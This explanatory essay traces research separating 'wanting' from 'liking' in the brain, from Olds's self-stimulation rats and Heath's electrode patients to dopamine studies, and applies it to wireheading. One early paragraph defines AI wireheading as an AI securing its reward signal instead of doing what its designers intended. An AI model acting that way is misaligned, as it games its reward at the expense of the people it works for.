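# Kent Berridge's separation of "wanting" from "liking", and what it means for wireheading

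## Brain stimulation and the belief that dopamine is pleasure, 1954 to 1988

Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, studies how the brain produces motivation and pleasure. Since 1989, Berridge, Terry Robinson and their colleagues have gathered evidence that these are separate processes. The brain can drive an animal towards a reward without making the reward more pleasant, and an animal can enjoy a reward that it will make no effort to get. Berridge uses "wanting" for the motivational pull of rewards and their cues, and "liking" for a measurable pleasure reaction. Berridge (2018) explains in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that the quotation marks indicate processes that an observer can detect from outside and that may occur with or without a conscious feeling.

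The distinction between "wanting" and "liking" affects how we interpret early brain stimulation experiments. When a rat presses a lever thousands of times an hour for a pulse of current in its brain, the pressing shows only that something motivates the rat to press. The rat may look very happy, but the pressing doesn't show whether it enjoys the current.

This behaviour is called wireheading, a word that the blog post *On Wireheading* traces to science fiction authors of the 1960s. In animals and people, it means stimulating the brain's reward system directly instead of obtaining real rewards such as food. The term also applies to an AI that secures its reward signal instead of doing what its designers meant the reward to encourage.

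The AI sense of wireheading depends on two terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The reward signal is a number the program receives that measures how good the present moment is. A game-playing program might receive 1 when it wins and 0 otherwise. The value function is the program's learned prediction of future reward, and it guides the program's choices. A strong position in the middle of a game brings no reward yet, but it has a high value because wins tend to follow from it.

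### The self-stimulation experiments

In the early 1950s, the classical theory explained reward without reference to pleasure. Olds (1958) summarised the theory in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. A need such as hunger heavily stimulates the nervous system, and a reward is anything that reduces that stimulation. On this theory, no animal should work to add stimulation to its own brain.

James Olds found the contrary case by accident. Working under the psychologist Donald Hebb at McGill University, he had set out to explore a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, according to the first-person account in HedWeb's *James Olds*. The National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999) reports that he was giving a rat quarter-second bursts of current in an open enclosure when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst.

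Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then gave rats control of the current and published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). They implanted electrodes in 15 rats, at sites that varied from rat to rat, and put each rat in a box with a lever. For three hours a day, pressing the lever sent current into the rat's brain, and for half an hour afterwards it did nothing. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the experimenters divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat responded at least once.

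SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, give the percentages for each site. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus, pressed the lever in 75 to 92 per cent of intervals while it worked and in 6 to 21 per cent once it stopped working. Stimulating the corpus callosum or the caudate made almost no difference. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay in the hearing pathway, never pressed the lever while it worked but pressed it in 21 to 31 per cent of intervals once it stopped working, which suggests that they disliked the current. The samples are small, with one to four rats at each site, and the score is coarse, since a rat that pressed once every half minute would reach 100 per cent.

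The famous press rates come from later experiments that Olds reviewed in 1958. A rat in his apparatus would step on the pedal by chance about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay under the only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. Rewarding current raised the rate to 200 or more an hour. Electrodes in the posterior hypothalamus frequently produced about 5,000 presses an hour, and a site in the midbrain produced up to 7,000, or nearly two a second. One rat kept up more than 2,000 an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Olds wrote only that animals with hypothalamic electrodes went on for as long as their physical endurance allowed, whereas *On Wireheading* describes rats that press until they die. Not every site produced such sustained pressing. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had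 access to the pedal for one hour or all 24.

Olds used a maze to test whether the pressing was just a compulsion that developed in a small box. Over four days, the rats' time on their first run of the day fell from more than 100 seconds to about 50, then 30, then 12. They had not yet received any current on these runs, so it could not have been driving them. They had learned where to get it and went there. In another apparatus, the rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next lever. They tolerated far more painful foot shocks than rats crossing for food after 24 hours without eating.

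These results rule out a simple motor compulsion and show how hard a rat will work for the current, but not what the current feels like to the rat. Olds described a rat that, after its first burst of current, sniffed in all the corners and handled whatever lay in its path until it hit the pedal again, which is not obviously a sign of contentment.

Still, researchers soon began to interpret reinforcement as pleasure. The 1954 title uses the term "positive reinforcement", which in the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's usage means only that a response becomes more frequent. By 1956 Olds was describing the sites as pleasure centres, and in a later article for a Caltech magazine he reported that many researchers took them to be the brain's counterparts of the "good things of life". Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits the 1954 paper with having "brought pleasure into the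 brain".

### Patients who stimulated themselves

Unlike rats, people can say what the current feels like. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950, most of them from the back wards of state mental hospitals. One man with narcolepsy carried a small stimulator with a built-in counter for seventeen weeks and could choose among several points in his brain. José Delgado, another pioneer of brain implants, summarised the case in *Physical Control of the Mind*. The man most often stimulated a point in the septal region. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one and often felt impatient and anxious.

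Heath himself did not treat frequent pressing as proof of pleasure. In the abstract of his 1963 paper on two patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, he reported that patients will stimulate some brain regions frequently for reasons other than pleasure.

Heath's best-known patient is a man whom the publications call B-19. He was 24, had epilepsy and a history of severe depression, and was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. The purpose was to change his sexual orientation (Moan and Heath, 1972, *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*). With a button wired to his septal region, B-19 stimulated himself 1,200 times in one three-hour period, 1,500 times on another occasion and 900 times on a third. The three-hour session averaged about 400 presses an hour, far below the rates of Olds's hypothalamic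 rats. He protested whenever the staff took the device away. The press counts come from a second paper Heath published in 1972, which the science writer John Horgan quotes in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*.

According to Heath, B-19 reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth (good will)" and sexual arousal. Moan and Heath's abstract also lists euphoria, relaxation and confidence. The stimulation also changed his response to a heterosexual pornographic film. Before it began, he had been indifferent to the film and rather angry at having to watch it. Afterwards, in the passages that HuffPost quotes, he readily agreed to see it again and became aroused. Heath then arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute while the electrodes were in place, and declared the treatment a success.

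This evidence should be treated with caution. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein, quoted in Horgan's article, accused Heath of working without controls and of "reading what he wanted into the data". Heath also had a result to defend, and the word "pleasure" comes from his paraphrase.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986) describes a case with no such agenda behind it. Doctors had placed an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's right thalamus to treat chronic pain, and she found that it also produced erotic sensations. She controlled the current with a dial, so there is no press count to compare with B-19's, but Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reproduces a long passage of the report on how she used it. She kept the current at 75 per cent of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. At the worst times she did this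 all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, until the fingertip she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

Portenoy and colleagues called the effect a "pleasurable response", but the woman's own description was more mixed. *Affective neuroscience of pleasure* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2008) quotes their report of a session at the clinic, in which she described erotic sensations "often intermixed with an undercurrent of anxiety", hot and cold sensations, and extreme thirst. She never reached orgasm. Berridge later argued that neither she nor B-19 gave clear evidence of pleasure. Even if she did feel pleasure, the strength of her compulsion is a poor guide to how much she enjoyed the current.

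### Dopamine and the anhedonia hypothesis

By the 1980s researchers had settled on dopamine as the chemical associated with the pleasure centres. Dopamine is a neurotransmitter, a substance that nerve cells use to signal to one another. The mesolimbic dopamine projection runs from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and related areas of the forebrain. The nucleus accumbens is near the septal area, and electrodes placed there also support self-stimulation. Berridge and Robinson (1998) noted in their review, *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, that food, sex, addictive drugs and current at self-stimulation sites all activate dopamine systems.

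Dopamine activity alone does not show what dopamine does, so much of the argument relied on experiments that removed its influence. Animals on drugs that block dopamine receptors work less for rewards and consume less of them. Rats whose dopamine neurons have been destroyed ignore food and water, even when food is right in front of them, and starve unless they are fed artificially. They can still walk, chew and swallow, at least under some conditions, so a loss of movement does not explain the whole effect.

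The neuroscientist Roy Wise inferred that dopamine blockers take away an animal's pleasure. This is the anhedonia hypothesis, named after the word for an inability to feel pleasure. Wise wrote that under the blockers "all of life's pleasures" lose their power to arouse the animal, including the learned pleasure of cues it associates with food or drugs. According to the hypothesis, dopamine synapses in the normal brain turn sensory signals into the experience of pleasure.

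The hypothesis was attractive because it connected several findings: animals press levers to activate the dopamine system, natural rewards and drugs also activate it, and animals without it stop seeking rewards. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, call it the dominant theory of the 1980s and say they believed it themselves. Wise later withdrew the claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure, and Berridge's experiments overturned it.

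The evidence that dopamine is pleasure relied on measures that could not separate pleasure from motivation. Suppose a rat on a dopamine blocker eats half as much sugar as before. The sugar may have become less pleasant, or it may taste as good as ever but no longer motivate the rat to go and get it. Either change would reduce how much the rat eats and how often it presses a lever for food, because eating and pressing both require motivation. The self-stimulation experiments have the same ambiguity, since a rise in pressing could come from more pleasure, a stronger urge to press, or both.

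Defining pleasure as whatever reinforces behaviour does not help either. Berridge and Kringelbach object that reinforcement is a measure of learning, and that an animal can enjoy something when it has no response to learn.

### Taste reactivity

To separate the two, an experimenter needs a measure of pleasure that does not depend on whether the animal pursues the reward. One such measure is taste reactivity. The experimenter infuses a small amount of solution directly into the animal's mouth and counts the resulting movements of the face and mouth. In rats, the solution goes through a fine tube implanted in the cheek. Sugar solution causes positive reactions, such as lip licking and rhythmic tongue protrusions, while bitter quinine causes head shakes and gapes, in which the mouth opens wide. Berridge treats the positive reactions as "liking" and the negative ones as "disliking" or disgust.

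Robinson and Berridge compare the method to the way parents judge whether a baby enjoys its food. Human newborns stick out their tongues or lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Young orangutans, monkeys and adult rats react in much the same way. These reactions need no training, and their presence in so many species suggests that they come from brain mechanisms inherited from common ancestors.

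Whether a rat that licks its lips feels anything is a separate question. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that an emotion is always a conscious feeling and that verbal report is the best evidence for one, in which case a rat's face can show a reaction but not an emotion. Berridge answers that even people can have emotional reactions without feeling them. In one experiment he cites, thirsty volunteers saw happy faces too briefly to notice them. They then poured and drank more of a fruit drink, although the mood they reported had not changed. On Berridge's view, the count of facial reactions measures the reaction he calls "liking" but doesn't show how much conscious liking goes with it.

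The test's most important feature for testing Wise's hypothesis was that the animal receives the taste without having to approach food, press a lever or choose between dishes. A loss of motivation therefore cannot lower the count simply by keeping the animal away from the food. Experimenters can use the test even on a rat without dopamine, which would starve beside a full dish, to see whether it still reacts to sugar as other rats do.

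## The experiments that separated "wanting" from "liking"

In the first taste reactivity tests of Wise's hypothesis, drugs that block dopamine receptors did not change rats' positive reactions to sugar, and neither did destroying the dopamine neurons themselves. Robinson and Berridge had expected the drugs to suppress those reactions and perhaps increase the rats' disgust.

Berridge, Venier and Robinson published the first lesion result in *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989). They injected rats with 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that kills dopamine neurons. The rats stopped eating and drinking and would have starved without help, but they reacted to tastes essentially as before. If dopamine loss dulled an animal's response to everything, the rats would have shown fewer reactions of every kind, and if it took away pleasure, the balance would have shifted from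 positive reactions to negative ones.

The experimenters concluded that dopamine gives rewards and their cues incentive salience, the property Berridge later called "wanting". A rat without dopamine can still recognize food by sight or smell, but isn't attracted to it and doesn't approach, even though food in its mouth tastes as good as ever.

### The 1998 depletion study

The 1989 result left room for doubt. The rats had lost 85 per cent of their dopamine on average, and some researchers thought the full effects required a loss of more than 90 or 95 per cent. Nobody had measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, where the lesions had probably left much of it. Berridge and Robinson therefore reported a more thorough study in 1998.

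The experimenters injected the toxin into both sides of the brain in 28 rats, where the fibres from the two main groups of midbrain dopamine neurons run close together. Ten control rats received the same injection without the toxin. Two of the lesioned rats died. Four began to eat again, and the experimenters excluded them because the study was meant to test whether "liking" could survive when "wanting" had gone. Twelve rats refused all food throughout the first series of tests, and the experimenters fed them through a stomach tube to keep them alive.

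On average, these twelve had lost 90 per cent of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a large region next to the accumbens, and 74 per cent in the accumbens. Eight had lost more than 98 per cent in the neostriatum. Only three had lost about 99 per cent or more in both regions.

In the first experiment, the rats received two strengths of sucrose, and bitter quinine, directly into the mouth. The lesioned rats made as many positive reactions to sucrose as the controls, and both groups reacted more to the stronger solution. The eight rats with the greatest neostriatal losses made more positive reactions than the controls (5.9 on average against 3.3), but the three most depleted rats did not show this increase. Those three made slightly more negative reactions than the controls to the weaker sucrose (3.0 against 1.4), but no negative reactions to the stronger solution. Quinine caused mostly negative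 reactions in both groups. The lesioned rats could still move their mouths normally and tell good tastes from bad, so neither paralysis nor a general loss of pleasure explains why they refused to eat.

A sceptic could reply that the facial reactions are only reflexes. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (Castro, Cole and Berridge, 2015) describes decerebrate rats, in which a cut through the midbrain has disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem. These rats still make the usual mouth movements to sweet and bitter tastes, but hunger no longer alters their reactions, and they cannot learn to dislike a taste that was followed by illness. If dopamine loss had similarly disconnected the face from the forebrain, normal reactions to sugar would be weak evidence of pleasure.

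Berridge and Robinson's second experiment tested this possibility on eight lesioned rats and seven controls. The rats tasted a new sweet solution and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After three such pairings, both groups reacted to the solution with gapes and head shakes instead of licking their lips. Two of the three most depleted rats stopped making positive reactions. The third made as many as before, but all three made many more negative ones. A decerebrate rat cannot learn this, so the lesioned rats' forebrains must still have been controlling their reactions.

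The experiment also counts against the idea that dopamine's main role is to teach an animal the value of a reward, since these rats learned a new value with very little dopamine. However, they only learned to dislike a taste, and Berridge and Robinson left open whether such rats could learn to like a taste more.

The third experiment tested whether "liking" could be increased in a brain with almost no dopamine. Diazepam, the sedative sold as Valium, makes normal rats eat more and react more positively to sugar. It increased positive reactions in seven lesioned rats as much as in five controls. In the three most depleted rats the average rose from 4.65 to 14.3, although three animals were too few for the change to be statistically significant. "Liking" could therefore still rise above its usual level when almost all dopamine was gone.

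The groups were small, and the claim about 99 per cent depletion depends on three rats. Samples this small could miss a modest loss of pleasure. But a modest loss would not explain why a rat starves next to food, and the largest difference in the first experiment was in the opposite direction.

The second experiment shows that the forebrain evaluates the taste, but it doesn't show that the rat consciously enjoys it. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) describes a six-year-old boy born with almost no brain tissue above the thalamus. He smiled when people spoke to him and giggled when they played with him. Berridge and Kringelbach take such cases as evidence that structures below the cortex can generate many normal pleasure reactions. The boy's laughter looks like enjoyment, but an observer cannot independently check what he felt, or what a rat feels.

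### Dopamine blockers and bursts of licking

The evidence from dopamine blockers was at first less consistent. Parker and colleagues found that one blocker, pimozide, gradually reduced positive reactions if the taste continued for more than a few minutes. According to Berridge and Robinson, a joint re-examination with other researchers failed to reproduce the crucial evidence. By 1998, every laboratory that had studied the question agreed that these drugs do not make tastes less pleasant, as measured by taste reactivity.

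Rats' licking suggests a different answer. A rat drinking from a spout licks five to seven times a second, in bursts that are longer when the solution is sweeter. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (D'Aquila, 2024) reviews experiments in which raclopride, a drug that blocks the D2 family of dopamine receptors, shortened the bursts much as diluting the sugar does. If the length of a burst measures how good the sugar tastes, the drug made the sugar taste worse.

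Castro and colleagues reply that a rat has to approach a spout and drink from it voluntarily, so its licking depends on motivation as well as taste. The taste reactivity test requires neither approach nor voluntary drinking, and dopamine blockers do not change its results. This is a good reason to prefer taste reactivity, but it doesn't fully explain the licking data. D'Aquila found that raclopride did not delay the first lick and changed the number of licking bursts only after the rats had been drinking for a few minutes, as if they had tasted the sugar and found it disappointing. A simple loss of motivation should have appeared from the start, as it did when D'Aquila blocked the D1 family of receptors instead.

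D'Aquila concludes that D1 receptors help start reward-directed behaviour and that D2 receptors help evaluate the reward, perhaps including its pleasantness. But nearly all the detailed data on burst timing come from D'Aquila's own laboratory, and the review calls for independent evidence.

### More dopamine without more "liking"

If dopamine causes "wanting" but not "liking", raising it should make animals work harder for a reward without increasing their facial reactions to it. An early test used the same kind of electrode as the self-stimulation experiments. Stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, where Olds had found some of his most effective sites, also makes rats eat, and one explanation was that the current made food taste better. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein, the critic of Heath's work, tested this by stimulating the region while sugar or quinine entered the rats' mouths.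 The current made the rats eat more than four times as much as normal but did not increase their positive reactions to sugar. If anything, the rats gaped and shook their heads more.

This experiment is especially relevant to wireheading because it separates the two processes at a site where animals will press a lever for current. It does not rule out that the current itself felt pleasant. As Berridge and Kringelbach acknowledge, an electrode could produce a pleasant internal state without improving the taste of food. Olds had become less certain too, writing in his last publication (1977) that the question of whether the rewarding sites had a common denominator such as pleasure was "unanswered".

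Later experiments raised dopamine more selectively. In 2000 Wyvell and Berridge injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens of rats that had learned to associate a cue with sugar. When the cue appeared, the rats worked harder for sugar than they did without the drug, but their facial reactions to its taste did not become more positive. The extra effort was tied to the cue, so a general increase in activity probably doesn't explain it.

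Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mice with a mutation that keeps their dopamine levels permanently high. The mutants performed better than ordinary mice in a runway with a sweet reward at the end, but they did not show more "liking" when they tasted the reward. Amphetamine had given the rats a brief surge of dopamine, so the result holds for both brief and lasting increases.

### Hedonic hotspots

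Other chemicals do increase "liking", but only at particular sites. Berridge's laboratory found these sites, called hedonic hotspots, by injecting tiny amounts of a drug at one point after another and counting the rats' reactions to sugar. In rats, each hotspot is about one cubic millimetre. The one in the nucleus accumbens is towards the front and top of the medial shell, the structure's inner part, and makes up only about a tenth of the whole structure.

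Stimulating any of the three major types of opioid receptor in the accumbens hotspot at least doubles positive reactions to sucrose. So does anandamide, a substance made by the brain that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Stimulating dopamine there increases how much rats eat by as much as opioids do, but leaves "liking" unchanged. Further back in the medial shell is a "coldspot", where opioid drugs instead cut positive reactions to about half their normal level. Stimulating mu opioid receptors in the coldspot still increases eating by as much as it does in the hotspot.

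Opioids can increase both "wanting" and "liking" in the hotspot, and in the coldspot they increase "wanting" while reducing "liking". It is therefore too simple to call dopamine the "wanting" chemical and opioids the "liking" chemical.

A second hotspot lies at the back of the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the accumbens' output. Opioids there more than double "liking", and so does orexin, a chemical from the hypothalamus involved in hunger and arousal. Blocking opioid signals in either hotspot prevents stimulation of the other from increasing "liking".

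Intense "liking" is easier to disrupt than "wanting". A much larger network generates "wanting", and dopamine or opioids can increase it at many sites where they do not increase "liking". Ordinary "liking" is fairly robust and survives damage to the accumbens hotspot. It is lost after damage to the hotspot in the ventral pallidum, and rats with that injury gape at sugar as if it were bitter.

### Evidence from people

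Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, so it is a rough human counterpart to the lesion experiments. Robinson and Berridge report that people with the disease gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about those and other rewards. If dopamine were necessary for pleasure, they should have enjoyed the sweet tastes less. The patients still had more dopamine than the most depleted rats, but they could report how much they liked a taste, which rats cannot do.

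Drug studies in people show a similar pattern. Suppressing dopamine can lower how much people say they want cocaine without lowering how much they say they like it. When amphetamine raises dopamine in the accumbens, the size of the increase correlates much better with ratings of wanting than with ratings of liking. Some Parkinson's patients who take high doses of drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors develop compulsions to gamble, shop or use pornography, yet they typically don't report intense pleasure from these activities.

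A study of cocaine users by Marian Fischman suggests that motivation can also occur without conscious desire. The users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for saline. They could not feel any effect from the dose, and the experimenters detected no effect on their heart or blood pressure. The users said that both buttons delivered placebo, and often insisted that they had sampled the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more often.

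Robinson and Berridge interpret this as "wanting" without conscious desire or pleasure, but Berridge and Kringelbach cite Fischman's work as an example of unconscious "liking". The users' choice fits both readings, because they might have pressed for something they "liked" without consciously feeling pleasure. The study shows that people can work for a drug while saying they get nothing from it.

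Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020) adapted the animal method for humans in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*. They gave 131 healthy volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo, and offered them chocolate milk or gentle strokes on the forearm. The volunteers rated their wanting and liking, and squeezed a handgrip to improve their chance of getting the reward. Electrodes on the face recorded activity in the muscles used in smiling and frowning.

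Neither drug changed the ratings of wanting or liking. Both reduced the effort volunteers made for food, measured on a scale based on each person's strongest grip. Average effort was 80 with placebo, 75 with the dopamine blocker and 74 with the opioid blocker. While volunteers received the reward, smiling increased with liking in the placebo group and, less strongly, in the dopamine-blocker group, but not in the opioid-blocker group. This fits the animal findings, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

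*Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* reports another placebo-controlled trial of the same two drugs. The opioid blocker reduced wanting, and the dopamine blocker had no robust effect. This is consistent with the overlap in the hotspot experiments, but gives little support to the simple view that dopamine controls human wanting and opioids control human liking.

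### The incentive-sensitization theory of addiction

In 1993 Robinson and Berridge applied the distinction to addiction. Repeated, intermittent use of a drug can sensitize the dopamine system in vulnerable people, so that it responds more strongly to the drug and its cues. This change can last months or years after drug use stops, in both animals and people. If dopamine produces "wanting", cues such as a syringe or a familiar bar can trigger increasingly strong urges even as the drug gives no more pleasure than before.

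The older view, that people remain addicted to avoid withdrawal, does not easily explain why many relapse long after withdrawal has ended, or why cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal, is so addictive. Robinson and Berridge do not think their theory covers everyone who uses drugs. Only 25 to 40 per cent of those who try heroin become addicted, and many heavy users stop by their thirties or forties.

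Thirty years later, Robinson and Berridge consider the essence of the theory unchanged. They say recent studies have confirmed that "wanting" can separate from liking in addicted people, and that the field has gradually accepted their account of dopamine. But they give examples of prominent addiction researchers who still write as if dopamine were a main source of drug pleasure.

### The pleasure of cocaine and music

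Those researchers can point to cocaine and amphetamine, which raise dopamine and which many people find intensely pleasant. Berridge and Kringelbach offer two explanations. The drugs also cause the brain to release its own opioids, which could act on the hotspots and produce real "liking". Alternatively, extra "wanting" makes people and activities seem more attractive, and users may mistake this for pleasure.

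The opioid explanation can be tested by blocking opioids, which should reduce the euphoria if the explanation is right. If the other explanation is right, and people can mistake "wanting" for pleasure whenever dopamine is high, then the normal pleasure ratings of Parkinson's patients are weaker evidence that pleasure survives when dopamine is low.

The same problem is clearer with music. Ferreri, Mas-Herrero, Zatorre and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, gave 27 people levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, and risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors. Levodopa increased their pleasure in music and their motivation to hear it, and risperidone reduced both. Co-author Antoni Rodríguez-Fornells argued in a summary for the Catalan research institution ICREA that dopamine may play different or additional roles in people, particularly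 with abstract rewards.

Berridge and Kringelbach's suggestion about cocaine could apply here too, since a person more drawn to a piece of music may also report enjoying it more. But levodopa did not raise ratings of pleasure in an earlier study they cite, so the conflict may reflect a real difference between music and other rewards.

Opioids do not clearly explain musical pleasure either. Mas-Herrero, Ferreri and colleagues (2023), in *The role of opioid transmission in music-induced pleasure*, gave 21 people an opioid drug and an opioid blocker before they listened to music. Neither changed how much pleasure they reported or how often they had chills. The drugs changed only their skin conductance, a sign of arousal.

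A brain-imaging study from April 2026 points towards arousal as well. Fritz, Girbardt and colleagues scanned fifteen people in silence, during pleasant music and during a deliberately dissonant version of it (*Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans*). Listeners rated the pleasant version 83.5 out of 100 for pleasantness and the dissonant version 30.5. A tracer that binds to D1 receptors bound slightly less during music than in silence, which suggests that music engaged the dopamine system. But the tracer's average binding in the striatum was the same for both versions. The tracer is not a very sensitive measure of dopamine, since in earlier studies of rats and monkeys its binding did not change even when drugs raised or lowered dopamine.

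## Are wireheads happy? The argument on LessWrong, 2010 to 2012

People who write about wireheading often assume that a wirehead would be blissful. According to HedWeb, the website of the philosopher David Pearce, wireheading "never ceases to feel sublime", however often the subject presses the button. In 2010 Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, challenged this assumption in *Are wireheads happy?*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, ethics and AI. He asked whether wireheads were having any fun at all.

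He began with cases from his own life. After eating one Pringle, he badly wanted another, though he didn't think they tasted any better than before. When he tried to write a novel, he loved every second of it, but never got past the second chapter because he couldn't make himself sit down and start.

He then explained that the brain has separate circuits for wanting, which dopamine activates, and liking, which opioids activate. Stimulation might therefore drive only the wanting circuit. Someone could find a black-market surgeon and end up desperate to keep the current running, without being happy.

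Alexander did not discuss any patient with such an electrode. His argument shows that a wirehead could be unhappy if the circuits are separate.

### The Michigan study

Alexander cited "a University of Michigan study" as evidence that the circuits are separate. By his account, researchers could knock out either circuit in rats without affecting the other. Rats without the "liking" circuit ate exactly as much but stopped licking their lips, and areas associated with pleasure no longer showed up on an MRI scan. Rats without the "wanting" circuit enjoyed food but made little effort to get it.

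He did not name the study, but he quoted a remark by Berridge that appears in *Why “wanting” and “liking” something simultaneously is overwhelming*, a 2007 University of Michigan press release about an experiment by Kyle Smith and Berridge. An opioid in the accumbens hotspot made rats eat three times as much as normal and increased their "liking" reactions to sugar. Blocking opioids in a second hotspot prevented the extra "liking", but the rats still ate three times as much.

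Smith and Berridge had therefore blocked an increase in "liking" rather than eliminated "liking" itself. Alexander was right that the rats' eating did not change when the extra "liking" disappeared, but they were eating triple the normal amount. The experimenters identified the neurons the drug had activated by treating the brain tissue with chemicals, a technique called Fos mapping, not with an MRI scan. The rats that enjoyed food without seeking it sound like the dopamine-depleted rats in Berridge's earlier studies. The drug that tripled eating was an opioid, which doesn't fit Alexander's division between dopamine for wanting and opioids for liking.

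*Distinct opioid circuits determine the palatability and the desirability of rewarding events* reports an experiment closer to what Alexander described. Hunger normally makes sugar taste better to rats and changes how hard they work for it. An opioid blocker in the ventral pallidum or the accumbens shell prevented the change in taste without affecting the rats' efforts to get sugar. In the basolateral amygdala, the same drug prevented the change in effort without affecting the taste. Alexander's premise is therefore better supported than his account of the evidence for it.

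### What the electrode patients felt

The human cases are the evidence for whether real wireheads are like Alexander's imaginary one. When Berridge and Kringelbach re-examined the reports on B-19, Heath's best-known patient, they found no quotation of him saying that the stimulation felt pleasurable. Heath recorded no exclamation of enjoyment either. The current made B-19 want to press the button again and want more sex, but it never served as a substitute for sex. Berridge and Kringelbach interpret the woman with the thalamic electrode similarly.

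They suggest that the current gave incentive salience to the button and to pressing it. A person could then "want" to press again without enjoying the result or even expecting to enjoy it. Berridge and Kringelbach later called this a "sham reward", which an observer, and perhaps even the patient, could mistake for pleasure. It could also become unpleasant without weakening. They compare it to the torture of Tantalus, whom the gods of Greek myth tempted forever with food and drink just out of reach.

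There are several reasons to doubt this interpretation. The lack of a quotation is weak evidence, because Heath was summarising what B-19 felt and may have left out his exact words. Heath's patient with narcolepsy did say the stimulation made him feel "good". Sexual arousal is often pleasant even without an orgasm, and something can be enjoyable without replacing sex.

A bigger problem is that almost any favourable report can be dismissed as describing a sham reward. If patients who describe warmth and euphoria may be mistaking "wanting" for pleasure, their testimony can never show that an electrode feels good. Researchers would need a separate measure, such as facial reactions. Berridge and Kringelbach note that Heath reported no behavioural signs of pleasure in B-19, which slightly supports their case.

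A commenter on *On Wireheading* pointed out another weakness of testimony, which is that a patient who has lost the button might say anything to get it back. The commenter proposed questioning patients only after ruling out any chance that their answers would restore the current, though this might amount to torture.

In *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* (2011), Berridge and Kringelbach judged that the famous electrodes were unlikely to have caused "much true pleasure". By 2015 they still thought that most published cases did not look very pleasant, but they now left open whether some electrodes cause "liking" and called for more studies.

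Some newer evidence comes from deep brain stimulation, in which doctors implant electrodes to treat conditions such as depression and Parkinson's disease. Berridge and Kringelbach describe a 2008 report by Schlaepfer and colleagues on depressed patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. The patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. During stimulation, one man remarked that he was in Cologne and had never visited its cathedral, and he went the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, a favourite pastime before her depression. Schlaepfer and colleagues saw no "liking" effects.

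These patients are the clearest human example of stimulation producing a desire without noticeable pleasure, and their electrodes were in roughly the same region as B-19's. But they barely noticed the current, whereas B-19 protested when he lost it. His electrode clearly had an effect that theirs did not, and that effect might have included pleasure.

Another patient had an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in treating Parkinson's disease. When doctors first turned it on, she behaved as if she were in love with two neurologists. She then bought clothes without restraint. As the stimulation continued, she became tense and hostile and believed her sons were plotting to get her money. Her case shows that strong motivation can accompany growing distress, but it doesn't show whether she enjoyed the early stages.

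People might also press a button for relief. Kringelbach has seen stimulation dramatically relieve chronic pain, and other electrodes may reduce anxiety or depression. Such a patient would have a good reason to keep pressing without being in bliss.

### What choices reveal

Alexander's second argument was about ordinary choices. Economists often treat what people do as better evidence of their preferences than what they say, an approach called revealed preference. Alexander recalled an example from the economist Steven Landsburg. Two out of three New Yorkers tell pollsters they would rather live somewhere else, but they are all free to leave and have stayed, so they must be lying. By the same logic, a person who works long hours, buys an iPhone and has no time for their family must value iPhones more than family.

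If motivation and enjoyment are different, this person may be telling the truth when they say family matters more. They may enjoy time with their family more than the phone but feel a stronger drive to work and buy things. Alexander argued that the overtime could then be as much a "hijacking" of their true preferences as a revelation of them.

The best support for this argument comes from addiction. In *Decision utility, the brain, and pursuit of hedonic goals*, Berridge and Aldridge describe how a drug cue can trigger an urge strong enough to make a person relapse despite an earlier commitment to abstain. It would be odd to treat the relapse as a better guide than the commitment to what is good for that person. The woman with the thalamic electrode begged others to limit her access to it and then demanded it back. Both were choices, so an observer cannot simply infer her true preference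 from her behaviour.

The argument applies less clearly to overtime and iPhones. Alexander relied mainly on introspection, and commenters proposed explanations that do not require separate systems for wanting and liking. People may give up some pleasure now for security later, or overvalue a reward that is close at hand. A second Pringle takes almost no effort to eat, and would be less tempting if each bag contained only one.

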